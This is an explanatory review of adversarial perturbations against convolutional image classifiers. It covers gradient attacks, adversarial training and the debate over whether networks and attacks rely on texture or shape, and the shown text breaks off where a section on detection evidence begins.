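# Do adversarial perturbations exploit texture rather than shape? What drawing them shows about the features of image classifiers

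## What is an adversarial perturbation, and what would it mean for one to exploit texture?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to make a given classifier misclassify it. The two versions usually look the same to a person. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) credited the discovery to earlier work by Szegedy and others, which also found that a perturbation made for one network often fools another network with a different design or different training images. Researchers call this transfer. It suggests that the errors depend partly on the images and not only on the quirks of one model, and texture is a plausible cause. If classifiers rely on surface pattern (fur, bark, brickwork) more than on outline, then a change too faint to disturb any outline might still alter fur enough that the network scores it as feathers.

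### The classifier and its images

A convolutional neural network takes in an image as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue, and outputs one score per class. It is built from filters, which are small blocks of weights that often cover three pixels by three. At every position in the image, the network multiplies each of a filter's weights by the corresponding number and adds up the products. The sum is large where the patch matches the filter's pattern, such as a dark-to-light edge at one angle. The network usually sets negative sums to zero, then passes the resulting map of responses to the next layer, which applies its own filters in the same way.

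Each layer widens the receptive field, the region of the image that can affect one number in a map. One layer of three-by-three filters gives a field three pixels wide, and two layers give five. Layers that skip positions or merge neighbours make the field grow faster. At the end, common designs such as ResNet-50 average each map over all positions and compute every class score as a weighted sum of those averages. Averaging preserves how strongly a pattern occurs overall but discards its location. That makes texture an easy cue for such a network to use, although a deep layer with a wide receptive field can respond to an arrangement of parts before the averaging.

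A final function, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, which is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the true class. A standard model is one trained only on unmodified images.

The experiments on texture and perturbations mostly use a handful of image sets. CIFAR-10 has the smallest images. It contains 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, in ten classes such as airplane, cat, ship and truck (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). At that size, a cat's coat covers a few dozen pixels. In *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang and Zhu (2019) made test images with altered textures or shuffled patches for two other image sets, but left out CIFAR-10 because its resolution was too low.

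ImageNet is a large dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes. Researchers commonly resize the photographs to 224 by 224 pixels. Some classes are closely related, such as several breeds of sled dog, so an error can be as minor as mistaking one breed for another.

Smaller sets drawn from ImageNet save computing time. *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* (2016) introduced mini-ImageNet, which has 100 classes of 600 images, each 84 by 84 pixels. It was made for few-shot learning, in which a model has to recognise new classes from one or a few examples, so 80 classes were used for training and the other 20 for testing. Later work, such as *Alignment Based Matching Networks for One-Shot Classification and Open-Set Recognition* (2019), often uses 64 classes for training, 16 for validation and 20 for testing. An ordinary classifier needs test images from the classes it trained on, so a study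 of ordinary classification has to split the images within each class instead. Imagenette is smaller, with ten ImageNet classes that the catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning software library, describes as easily classified. According to the catalogue, Jeremy Howard of fast.ai put the set together, and it comes in full size and in versions of 320 and 160 pixels. Researchers can also resize these images to 224 by 224.

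### How an attack computes the change

The simplest case is a classifier that multiplies each of the $n$ numbers in an image $x$ by a weight and adds up the results, for a score of $w \cdot x$. A perturbation $\eta$ changes that score by $w \cdot \eta$. Suppose no number may change by more than $\varepsilon$, the perturbation budget. The score rises most if each number increases by $\varepsilon$ where its weight is positive and decreases by $\varepsilon$ where it is negative. If the average absolute weight is $m$, the score rises by $\varepsilon m n$.

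Goodfellow and colleagues based their explanation of adversarial perturbations on this sum. Each change is tiny, but there are $n$ of them and they all move the score in the same direction. The effects of random noise mostly cancel. If the weights are of similar size, noise of strength $\varepsilon$ typically moves the score by about $\varepsilon m \sqrt{n}$. The aligned perturbation therefore moves the score about 55 times as far as random noise does for a CIFAR-10 image, and nearly 390 times as far for an image of 224 by 224 pixels.

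A network is not linear, but over a short enough step its loss $J$ behaves almost as if it were:

$$J(x+\eta) \approx J(x) + \eta \cdot \nabla_x J(x)$$

The last term contains the input gradient, the rate of change of the loss with respect to each number in the image. Backpropagation, the procedure that also drives training, delivers it in one pass. The input gradient now plays the part of the weights, and the best move within the budget is the fast gradient sign step (FGSM), where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $y$ for the true class:

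$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The sign function discards magnitude, so a pixel that barely affects the loss is changed by as much as one that affects it strongly. This will matter for any claim about texture.

The fast-gradient step works, but the theory that inspired it, that networks are excessively linear, can hardly be the full explanation for adversarial perturbations. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined networks that are exactly linear within regions of the input space and change slope at the borders. An image and its fast-gradient version lay in different regions, and the attack direction crossed more borders than random directions did.

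If the slope changes along the way, it pays to recompute it. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats a small step of size $\alpha$:

$$x^{0} = x, \qquad x^{t+1} = \text{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{x^{t} + \alpha \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big\}$$

The clipping keeps every value within $\varepsilon$ of its original and inside the brightness range. Kurakin and colleagues moved each value by one brightness level per step and used ten steps for a budget of eight levels. The single fast step halved the accuracy of Inception v3, a Google classifier, on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images even at the smallest budgets, but larger budgets did little further damage until they reached 32 levels. The iterated version did more damage at every budget below 48 levels, and its changes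 were finer. None of these methods guarantees an error on a given image.

The attacks described so far are untargeted, which means they accept any wrong class. On ImageNet, the network often just mistakes one sled dog for another. For a targeted attack, Kurakin and colleagues computed the loss for a chosen wrong class instead of the true one, and stepped down its gradient instead of up. They chose the class that the network had rated least likely, which produces errors such as classifying a dog as an airplane.

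Projected gradient descent (PGD), the usual attack today, has nearly the same formula. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started from a random point within the budget and projected each step back onto the permitted set, which for a per-pixel budget means clipping. They restarted the attack 100,000 times on each of several images, and the final losses were close together. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, though the experiments don't rule out isolated points with higher loss.

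### Adversarial training

The same attack can serve as a training method. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

The inner maximisation looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that raises the loss $L$ most without changing any number in the image by more than $\varepsilon$. The outer minimisation looks for weights that make this worst-case loss low on average over the data. In practice, training alternates between the two. For each batch of images, it runs PGD against the current weights, then updates the weights on the perturbed images with their true labels.

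On CIFAR-10, the network trained against seven-step attacks, with steps of two levels and a total budget of eight, classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly and 45.8% of images under a 20-step PGD attack. The same architecture reached 95.2% on clean images after standard training. In this literature, a "robust" model is usually one that keeps much of its accuracy under attacks within a stated budget, but loses some accuracy on clean images and still fails often.

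Substitutes that take less computation work less well. In experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, training on a mixture of clean and fast-gradient images cut the error rate on fast-gradient images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left it at 86.2%. But Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained only on fast-gradient images at larger perturbation budgets overfitted to them and had no resistance to PGD. Adversarial training also changes which features a network responds to, so the networks it produces are relevant to whether perturbations exploit texture.

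### What a budget of 8/255 allows

Digital images commonly store each colour value as one of 256 levels, from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255 lets every value move by eight levels, about 3% of the range. Some studies limit the Euclidean length of the perturbation instead, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If all $n$ numbers move by the full $\varepsilon$, that length is $\varepsilon \sqrt{n}$, which depends on the size of the image:

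| Image size | Numbers per image | Largest Euclidean length at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 (CIFAR-10) | 3,072 | 1.7 |
| 84 × 84 (mini-ImageNet) | 21,168 | 4.6 |
| 224 × 224 (ImageNet, resized) | 150,528 | 12.2 |

So "8/255" means the same change per pixel at every resolution, but a very different total change. Conversely, a Euclidean length of 1.74, spread evenly, changes each value by eight levels in a CIFAR-10 image but by little more than one in a 224 by 224 image. A finding at one resolution may not hold at another for this reason, and also because larger images have more visible texture.

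The two kinds of limit also permit different kinds of change. A Euclidean length of 1.74 is just enough to turn a single black pixel white. The per-pixel limit rules that out and favours faint changes across the whole image. If a dark animal at brightness 60 stands on pale ground at 200, the attack can lighten the animal by eight levels and darken the ground by eight. This reduces the step between them from 140 levels to 124, and the outline is still easy to see. People can therefore still see the shape partly because the attack isn't allowed to change the image enough to hide it, whatever the classifier relies on.

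### Texture and shape

Texture has no generally accepted definition. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) defines it as an image region with spatially stationary statistics, meaning that summaries of the local pattern are similar throughout the region. It defines object shape as the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, including those inside the silhouette. The paper also gives the awkward example of a picture packed with bottles, which counts as a texture even though a single bottle has a shape.

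*Design Characterization for Black-and-White Textures in Visualization* (2023) uses a definition of texture that Hawkins proposed in 1970, in which some local order repeats over a much larger region and consists of roughly uniform parts in a non-random arrangement. *A survey of exemplar-based texture synthesis* (2017) calls precise definition "a slippery task" and notes that every model of texture implies its own definition. The boundary between texture and shape also depends on how finely an image is described. In an example from *Graph entropies in texture segmentation of images* (2015), a fine enough description captures individual leaves as shapes, and a coarser one treats the whole mass of leaves as texture.

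A workable definition of texture is local, repeated surface pattern, the part of an image that remains after cutting it into patches and rearranging them. Shape is the arrangement of contours. Local shape is the shape of parts and edges, while global shape is the whole outline, or what *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?* (2023) describes as the global configuration of local components.

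Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, turned nearly the same distinction into operations on 224 by 224 images. They disrupted global shape by dividing each image into patches about 75 pixels wide and shuffling them, and local shape by doing the same with patches about 37 pixels wide. To suppress texture, they used a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but preserves strong edges. On 800 ImageNet images, the filter reduced their texture score to 0.52 of its original value, but it also reduced the shape score to 0.80. This is consistent with Zhang and Zhu's view that texture and shape cannot be perfectly separated.

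The choice of texture measure can determine in advance whether an attack counts as exploiting texture. Burgert and colleagues measured texture by local variance and high-frequency energy, which suits their purpose of validating a filter. But a perturbation that flips sign from pixel to pixel raises both quantities in any smooth area, whether or not the classifier responds, so almost every such attack changes texture by these measures. Under the stationarity definition, an attack changes texture only if it alters the pattern consistently across a region.

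### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"The perturbation exploits texture" is a claim about causes, and people tend to reach it from two weaker claims.

One claim is that the model uses texture. The usual evidence comes from cue-conflict images, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. A model with a texture bias labels this image "elephant". Burgert and colleagues point out that a model may classify these images by texture because the texture is more salient in them, without relying on it much in ordinary photographs.

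Exploiting texture could also mean that the perturbation changes the image's texture more than its contours. Texture here is measured by some summary of local patterns that ignores their position, such as a Gram matrix or a table of co-occurrence counts.

The strong claim is that the texture change causes the error. If so, undoing the texture change while leaving the rest of the perturbation in place should restore the right answer. The strong claim entails both weaker ones, at least for the image in question, but neither weaker claim entails the strong one.

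A network can rely mainly on texture and still make an adversarial error because of shape. Suppose a network distinguishes leopards from lions mainly by spots, so that painting spots on a lion changes the answer to "leopard", but also gives some weight to the contour of a mane. An attack on a photograph of a leopard could darken a thin ring of pixels around the head by eight levels and leave the coat unchanged. The filters for mane contours would respond, and the answer would become "lion".

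Suppose a network tells mugs from bowls by the handle alone, and someone uses one fast gradient sign step to attack a photograph of a mug on a smooth table. The loss hardly depends on the table's pixels, but the step uses only the sign of the gradient, so it changes each of them by the full eight levels and gives the table a fine grain. Any texture statistic would change across most of the picture. Yet if the grain is removed from the table and only the few hundred altered pixels around the handle are kept, the network still classifies the mug as a bowl.

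The two cases can easily occur together. A sign step against the leopard network could add a grain to the coat that the network's spot filters happen not to respond to, while the ring around the head causes the error. The model would then use texture and the perturbation would change texture, but the change in texture would not cause the error.

Adversarial errors can occur without texture. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression, with one weight per pixel, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of clean images, and 99% after a fast gradient sign step that changed each pixel by up to a quarter of the brightness range. Because each weight is fixed to one position, the model cannot recognise a repeated pattern wherever it appears, so texture in the ordinary sense cannot explain the failure. However, the perturbation was large, the images were digits, and a convolutional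 network may well fail on photographs for a different reason.

The best-known account of what perturbations exploit has a similar gap. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attribute adversarial errors to non-robust features. These are patterns that predict the class in the data, but a small perturbation can reverse their link to it. They define a feature as any function that assigns a number to an image, so non-robust features may include some textures as well as patterns that nobody has named. Even if their account is completely right, it doesn't settle whether the features that perturbations exploit are textures. They also grant that adversarial errors have other causes, and cite adversarial examples by Nakkiran that do not exploit non-robust features.

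## Do convolutional networks classify by texture or by shape in the first place?

Before 2018, the usual account of convolutional networks was that early layers detect edges, middle layers combine the edges into parts such as wheels, and late layers recognise the shape of a whole car. This account didn't explain why networks could still classify images after an algorithm had scrambled the outlines, or why they did badly on sketches, which have outlines but almost no surface pattern. These results led some researchers to suspect that networks recognise objects mainly by texture.

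### The cue-conflict experiment

To decide between the two accounts, Geirhos and colleagues tested networks and people on black silhouettes and edge drawings. The networks did much worse than people on the silhouettes, and the gap was larger on the edge drawings. But a network trained on photographs may fail on a drawing because drawings are unfamiliar, whether it normally relies on texture or shape. They therefore made cue-conflict images, such as the cat with elephant skin, which look more like photographs.

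They started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 everyday categories such as cat, car and clock. They added 48 texture images, three per category, which were mostly close-ups of skin or fur, or many copies of one object side by side. They kept only pictures that all four networks in the experiment classified correctly.

Style transfer then merged an object with a texture. The procedure adjusts the pixels of an image until it meets two targets inside a trained network. The responses in a deep layer must match the responses to the object photograph at each position, which preserves the layout of the object. The Gram matrices must match those of the texture image. If $F_{ip}$ is the response of filter $i$ at position $p$, the entries of a layer's Gram matrix are

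$$G_{ij} = \sum_p F_{ip} F_{jp}$$

The sum runs over all positions, so the matrix records which patterns occur together but not where they occur. Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 images this way.

Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second and then clicked on one of 16 category icons. For the networks, the experimenters mapped ImageNet's 1,000 classes onto the same categories. If $n_s$ answers match the shape and $n_t$ match the texture, then

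$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}$$

The shape bias calculation excludes answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. The shape bias was 95.9% for people and 22.1% for ResNet-50. Among the older networks, it ranged from 17.2% for VGG-16 to 42.9% for AlexNet.

To test whether the training images caused this texture bias, Geirhos and colleagues built Stylized-ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet in which every photograph is repainted in the style of a randomly chosen painting. Texture no longer predicts the class in these images, but the main outlines remain. A ResNet-50 trained only on them had a shape bias of 81%. Its top-5 accuracy (how often the true class is among the five highest-scoring classes) on ordinary ImageNet images was 82.6%, against 92.9% for the standard model. The standard model's top-5 accuracy on stylised images was only 16.4%. The texture bias therefore comes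 largely from the data rather than the architecture, since the same architecture can learn to recognise most objects without their usual textures.

Training on both image sets together also reduced errors on images with corruptions such as noise and fog. Geirhos and colleagues credited this improvement to the use of shape, but that explanation is less certain because Burgert and colleagues cite later work in which stylised training images improved robustness independently of shape bias.

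The cue-conflict experiment also replaces the whole texture, while an adversarial perturbation of eight brightness levels leaves a cat's fur looking like fur. The experiment can show that a network classifies a cat's outline filled with elephant skin as an elephant, but it doesn't measure how the network responds to a faint change in the fur.

### Small patches and fine detail

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, tested how well a network can classify images without global shape. They replaced many of the three-by-three filters in a ResNet-50 with one-by-one filters, which limits the receptive field of the last layer to 33, 17 or 9 pixels. The network, called BagNet, computes class scores for each small patch separately and averages them over the image, so it cannot use information about how the patches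 fit together. Its top-5 accuracy on ImageNet was 87.6% with 33-pixel patches and 80.5% with 17-pixel patches. The 17-pixel result is about the same as AlexNet's.

So most ImageNet photographs contain enough local evidence to identify the class. Ordinary networks varied in how much they relied on local evidence alone. Brendel and Bethge synthesised images that matched the Gram matrices of the originals but lacked their global shape, and VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. When they masked parts of an image more than 30 pixels apart, the combined effect on VGG-16's scores was close to the sum of the separate effects, as it would be for a BagNet. Deeper networks combined distant parts more, and the synthesis procedure doesn't work with ResNets, so the VGG-16 result doesn't carry over to them.

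Local evidence can also be shape rather than texture. BagNet's heatmaps placed most of the evidence around the edges of objects and on parts such as animals' eyes and legs. It detected flamingos by their beaks, and the tench, a large fish, often by the fingers of the angler holding it up. A beak is a shape, even though it fits inside a 33-pixel patch. BagNet is therefore good evidence that classifying ImageNet images doesn't require global shape, but it provides little evidence about whether classifiers use texture or local shape.

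Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, changed the fine detail of CIFAR-10 images with a Fourier transform, which expresses an image as a sum of waves of different frequencies. One filter removed every wave that repeats more than 11 times across the 32-pixel-wide image, so patterns finer than about three pixels disappeared. Another removed the same randomly chosen tenth of the waves from every image. The objects remained easy to recognise by eye, although Jo and Bengio relied on example pictures for this and didn't test people.

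They then trained a 200-layer ResNet on each version and tested it on all three:

| Training images | Error on normal images | Error without high frequencies | Error without random frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5.2% | 23.4% | 11.3% |
| Without high frequencies | 6.4% | 7.1% | 17.1% |
| Without random frequencies | 6.5% | 34.2% | 5.9% |
| All three | 5.4% | 7.3% | 6.3% |

A network trained on normal CIFAR-10 images clearly depends on fine detail, since its error rate more than quadrupled when that detail was removed. This dependence isn't necessary, because the network trained without high frequencies did almost as well on normal images. Depth made little difference, as a 92-layer version had similar gaps in error rate.

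Jo and Bengio suggested that adversarial perturbations work by destroying such superficial cues, but they didn't test any perturbations. Sharp contours contain high frequencies, as texture does, so blurring a ship's hull removes part of its shape as well as its surface detail. The experiment shows that the networks depend on the statistics of the training images, of which texture is only one possible part.

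### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues reject the claim that convolutional networks are inherently biased towards texture. They raise three objections to the cue-conflict experiment. First, the texture images also contained colour and pieces of contour, so the networks were never responding to texture alone. Second, style transfer spread the texture over the background as well as the object, which favours texture in any network that averages its feature maps over all positions. Third, people answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have steered them towards shape.

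Their own experiment removes one cue at a time from ordinary photographs, instead of combining conflicting cues, and measures how much accuracy remains. It used 50 ImageNet images from each of 16 categories. Twenty people saw one version of each image, again for a fifth of a second: the original, smoothed texture, large shuffled patches, small shuffled patches, or greyscale. Participants answered by choosing from a list of names instead of icons.

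A plain ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy without texture, 83% without global shape and 28% without local shape. People kept 98%, 97% and 76%. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape.

This contradicts the earlier work less than their title suggests. Geirhos and colleagues had claimed that texture matters more than *global* shape, and the plain ResNet-50 did lose slightly more accuracy from smoothing than from shuffling large patches. The main disagreement is about local shape, and it depends on the 28% figure.

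That number is doubtful, partly because shuffling a six-by-six grid creates false edges along ten lines across the picture and breaks up any texture whose pattern is wider than a patch, such as a giraffe's coat in close-up or a shelf of books. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that block-like artefacts could affect the models independently of the cue. They report that shuffling left texture fully intact, with a score of 1.000, but their formula caps the score at 1, so extra high-frequency energy from the false edges could not raise it.

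A further problem is that a network limited to 33-pixel windows, like BagNet, might do badly on the shuffled images even if it used those windows to recognise textures. The small patches are about 37 pixels wide, so a 33-pixel window fits inside one in only about 2% of positions.

The 80% is probably too high as a general estimate. Burgert and colleagues chose mostly images that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently, and these may contain enough redundant cues for a model to classify them without one. When they tested all 1,000 ImageNet classes, a ResNet-50 kept only 62% of its accuracy without texture and 24% without local shape. Part of that drop could come from the finer distinctions between classes. Their smoothing filter also left about half of the measured texture in place. Accuracy still fell substantially, which is enough to show that the model uses texture, the weakest of the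 three claims about texture, even if local shape matters more.

The scoring rule made a smaller difference. Burgert and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the model gave the category a probability above one half. Accepting the highest-scoring category instead raised the 28% to 36% but didn't change the order of the cues. In the test on all of ImageNet, 88% of classes depended more on local shape than on texture. Zebra, corn and stone wall were among the classes that depended unusually little on local shape.

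There is a deeper difficulty in comparing a loss of texture with a loss of shape, because the two operations may destroy different amounts of useful information. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put them on a common scale. They represented each image by fixed features based on wavelets, which record local patterns at several sizes, and measured the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. If this ratio is $J$, the damage done by an operation is

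$$\text{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{changed}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}$$

where SDI stands for Semantic Degradation Index. They built their image set by the same protocol, but used Gaussian blur to suppress texture and a smooth warping of the image to suppress shape, which avoids false edges. At similar values of the index, all five convolutional networks kept less accuracy under blur than under warping. This reverses the order that Burgert and colleagues found.

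The study by Jiang and colleagues establishes that the ranking of texture and shape depends on how one removes them, but it doesn't settle the matter in favour of texture. Blurring also weakened contours, lowering one of the two shape measures to 0.57 of its original value. Warping bends contours but leaves most of them connected, so it disrupts local shape much less than cutting the image into small patches does. The index may also be unreliable, because they fitted its feature space, with up to 512 dimensions before the final reduction, to the same 800 clean images that served as the reference. This may make the clean categories look more separable than they are.

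### Are the cue-conflict images reliable?

In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many of the original images don't show both cues clearly. In some, the texture covers the shape so thoroughly that nobody could name the shape. They asked 88 people to identify the cues and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture. Geirhos and colleagues had already noted that a substantial fraction of the images seemed hard for both people and networks.

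The shape-bias ratio doesn't show how often a model recognises either cue. A model that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has the same ratio as one that recognises 80% and 20%. Restricting the answers to 16 categories also makes the models look better at the task than they are. When Kim and colleagues let convolutional networks choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes, an average of 4% of the answers matched the shape and 21% matched the texture, while about three quarters matched neither.

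Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, has 6,000 images in 20 classes, ten with shape images that have little texture and ten with texture images that have little shape. The benchmark scores each image by the reciprocal of the correct class's rank in the model's output, so a correct class ranked second scores one half. It averages these values separately for shape and texture images. The texture preference is the texture average divided by the sum of the two averages. For ResNet-50 it was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on cue conflict. Results also differ for adversarially trained models, which rely more on shape than texture on cue conflict but show no significant shift on REFINED-BIAS.

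The value of 0.49 does not correct the old one, because the two benchmarks measure different things. REFINED-BIAS measures whether a model recognises a cue shown on its own, while cue conflict measures which cue the model follows when both are present. A network could recognise shapes and textures equally well and still follow the texture whenever they disagree. The new score also depends on which classes Kim and colleagues chose for each cue, and they judged the benchmark partly by whether it agreed with their expectations about different training methods.

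### Texture in photographs that models get wrong

All these tests alter the image. Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024), in *Err on the Side of Texture*, looked instead for the influence of texture on unaltered photographs. They first ran about 363,000 synthetic texture images, in 56 classes such as "fluffy" and "honeycombed", through networks trained on ImageNet. For texture $i$ and object class $j$, they defined the Texture Association Value as

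$$\text{TAV}_{ij} = P(j \mid i)\,(1 - H_i)\,P(i \mid j)\,(1 - H_j)$$

Here $P(j \mid i)$ is the share of images of texture $i$ that the network assigns to class $j$, and $P(i \mid j)$ is the share of texture images assigned to class $j$ that show texture $i$. The entropies $H_i$ and $H_j$ measure how widely each set of predictions is scattered. The value is high if the network assigns most images of one texture to one class and few images of other textures to that class.

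They then applied the measure to ImageNet-A, a collection of 7,500 photographs that ImageNet models confidently misclassify. Its creators call these unperturbed photographs "natural adversarial examples". In more than 90% of them, the identified texture differed from the dominant texture of the true class. In up to 60%, it also matched the dominant texture of the wrongly predicted class. Hoak and colleagues conclude that texture bias explains the errors.

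However, the method is partly circular. It identifies the texture in a photograph by comparing the model's output for the photograph with the model's associations for each texture. If the model misclassifies a photograph of a snake as a honeycomb, its output resembles its usual response to honeycomb textures, so the method will tend to label the photograph "honeycombed" whether or not it contains such a pattern. The method would therefore tend to find mismatched textures in misclassified photographs even if shape had caused every error.

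A check with ten graduate students gives the method some independent support. The students chose among four textures for each photograph and agreed with the method in 61% of cases, against 25% expected by chance. Agreement exceeded 90% for "hairy" and "fluffy" but was only 13% for "cobwebbed". The students saw only ordinary ImageNet validation images, so their answers don't remove the circularity for the misclassified images, where it matters most.

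In more straightforward tests on isolated textures, ResNet-50 classified more than 25,000 of the synthetic images, about 7%, as some object with nearly complete confidence. Earlier, *Explorations in Texture Learning* (2024) had found that a ResNet-50 strongly associated honeycombed textures with the honeycomb class, even though the pictures showed various other objects. Texture alone can therefore be enough for a confident classification, but these results don't show that texture determines the classification when a photograph also contains a shape.

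### Newer networks

The networks in the original cue-conflict experiment are now old. Burgert and colleagues also tested newer convolutional designs, such as ConvNeXt V2, and vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and let each patch draw on information from all the others or, in designs such as Swin, from those nearby. CLIP is a model trained to match images with their captions. The table gives the share of original accuracy that each kept:

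| | Without texture | Without global shape | Without local shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9% | 96.5% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-50, plain training | 79.5% | 83.2% | 27.6% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7% | 94.3% | 61.8% |
| EfficientNet | 89.2% | 87.0% | 24.0% |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 92.5% | 94.9% | 64.7% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 92.1% | 93.0% | 63.6% |
| Swin transformer | 90.6% | 92.4% | 71.3% |
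| CLIP (ViT) | 94.9% | 95.9% | 75.8% |

Training matters at least as much as the type of network. The two ResNet-50s have the same architecture, but when local shape was removed, the one with a modern training recipe kept more than twice as much accuracy as the other, and about as much as the standard vision transformer. The improvement isn't universal, since EfficientNet did worse than the plain ResNet-50 on that test. Some of the gain may come from familiarity, because modern training often masks or distorts parts of images in ways that resemble the test.

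Large vision transformers also tend to come out as more shape-based on other measures from 2026. Jiang and colleagues found that transformers generally kept more accuracy than convolutional networks under both blur and warping. On REFINED-BIAS, Kim and colleagues found a significant shape preference in open versions of CLIP and in DINOv2, a family of transformers trained without labels. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that simple classifiers using the internal features of several recent transformers could still separate objects from their backgrounds after the textures were randomised. This shows that shape is enough for that task, but not how much the models use texture to name the object.

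Texture bias still appears in recent research. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), standard image encoders mostly followed texture on cue-conflict images made from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, while encoders trained with language guidance shifted towards shape.

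## Do adversarial perturbations change the texture of an image more than its shape?

By the usual measures, adversarial perturbations change an image's texture more than its shape, but so does almost any faint noise. The comparison uses one measure for texture and another for shape, each applied to the image before and after the attack, and the result depends heavily on the choice of measures.

### Measures of texture and shape

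The Gram matrix from style transfer can serve as a texture measure, since it records which filters respond together but not where. *Beyond Gradients* (2022), a paper on reconstructing training images, divides each entry by the total size of the feature maps and compares two images by the squared differences between their matrices:

$$D = \sum_{i,j} \big( G_{ij}(x') - G_{ij}(x) \big)^2$$

A grey-level co-occurrence matrix needs no network. It counts how often a pixel of brightness level $i$ has a neighbour of level $j$, in a fixed direction and at a fixed distance. Dividing by the number of pairs gives a table of proportions $P_{ij}$. *Defense-friendly Images in Adversarial Attacks* (2020) lists several summaries of this table, including

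$$\text{contrast} = \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}(i-j)^2, \quad \text{homogeneity} = \sum_{i,j} \frac{P_{ij}}{1+(i-j)^2}, \quad \text{energy} = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} P_{ij}^2}$$

Contrast is the mean squared difference between neighbouring pixels. Homogeneity is high when neighbours are similar, and energy is high when a few combinations of pixel values make up most of the neighbouring pairs.

Researchers usually measure changes in shape by comparing edge maps of the original and perturbed images. The Canny edge detector blurs an image slightly, finds steep changes in brightness, thins them to narrow lines and discards the weak ones. Precision is the share of edge pixels in the perturbed image that were already edges in the original, and recall is the share of original edge pixels that survive. Their harmonic mean, F1, is 1 if the two maps are identical.

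Many studies instead use the Fourier spectrum, which gives the perturbation's strength at each frequency. It doesn't directly measure texture or shape, although people often treat it as evidence about texture.

### A checkerboard on a grey patch

Suppose a perturbation alternately adds and subtracts 8/255 across the pixels of a flat grey patch, in a checkerboard pattern. Neighbouring pixels that were equal now differ by 16/255, or about 0.063 of the brightness range, so the contrast rises from 0 to about 0.004. If the same pattern crosses a boundary between two areas whose brightness differs by 0.5, that difference changes by at most 0.063, or about an eighth. The edge map will probably not change at all, because the initial blur averages out the alternating changes.

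So the texture measure has gone from nothing to something while the outline is intact, and no classifier was involved. Random noise has much the same effect. If a coin toss decides the sign at each pixel, half of the neighbouring pairs remain equal and half differ by 16/255, which gives an average contrast of about 0.002. More generally, if two neighbours already differ by $d$, independent random changes of size $\varepsilon$ raise the expected squared difference to

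$$d^2 + 2\varepsilon^2$$

In fur whose neighbouring pixels differ by about 0.1, co-occurrence contrast rises from 0.010 to 0.012. The relative increase is therefore largest where the image has the least texture.

The measured contrast also depends on which neighbours are compared and how brightness is grouped. Diagonal neighbours on a checkerboard have the same brightness, so counting diagonal pairs gives a contrast of zero. Some analyses first merge the 256 brightness levels into a few broad ones. With eight levels, each 32 steps wide, the checkerboard disappears on a patch of brightness 112 but shows up fully on a patch of brightness 128, where its light and dark squares fall into different levels.

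Any claim that attacks target texture therefore needs a comparison with random noise of equal size. One simple control would keep the size of the change at each pixel but randomise the sign. If the attack shifts the texture measure more than this control does, or disturbs the edge map less, the attack's choice of signs contributes to the difference. Without the control, a large shift in texture might only reflect a small perturbation spread over the whole image.

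### What ordinary attacks do to local statistics

Few studies directly measure whether ordinary attacks change texture more than shape. For mini-ImageNet, there seems to be no published comparison of how much a standard attack such as PGD changes co-occurrence counts or Gram matrices and how much it changes edge maps. The nearest evidence comes from work on detecting attacks.

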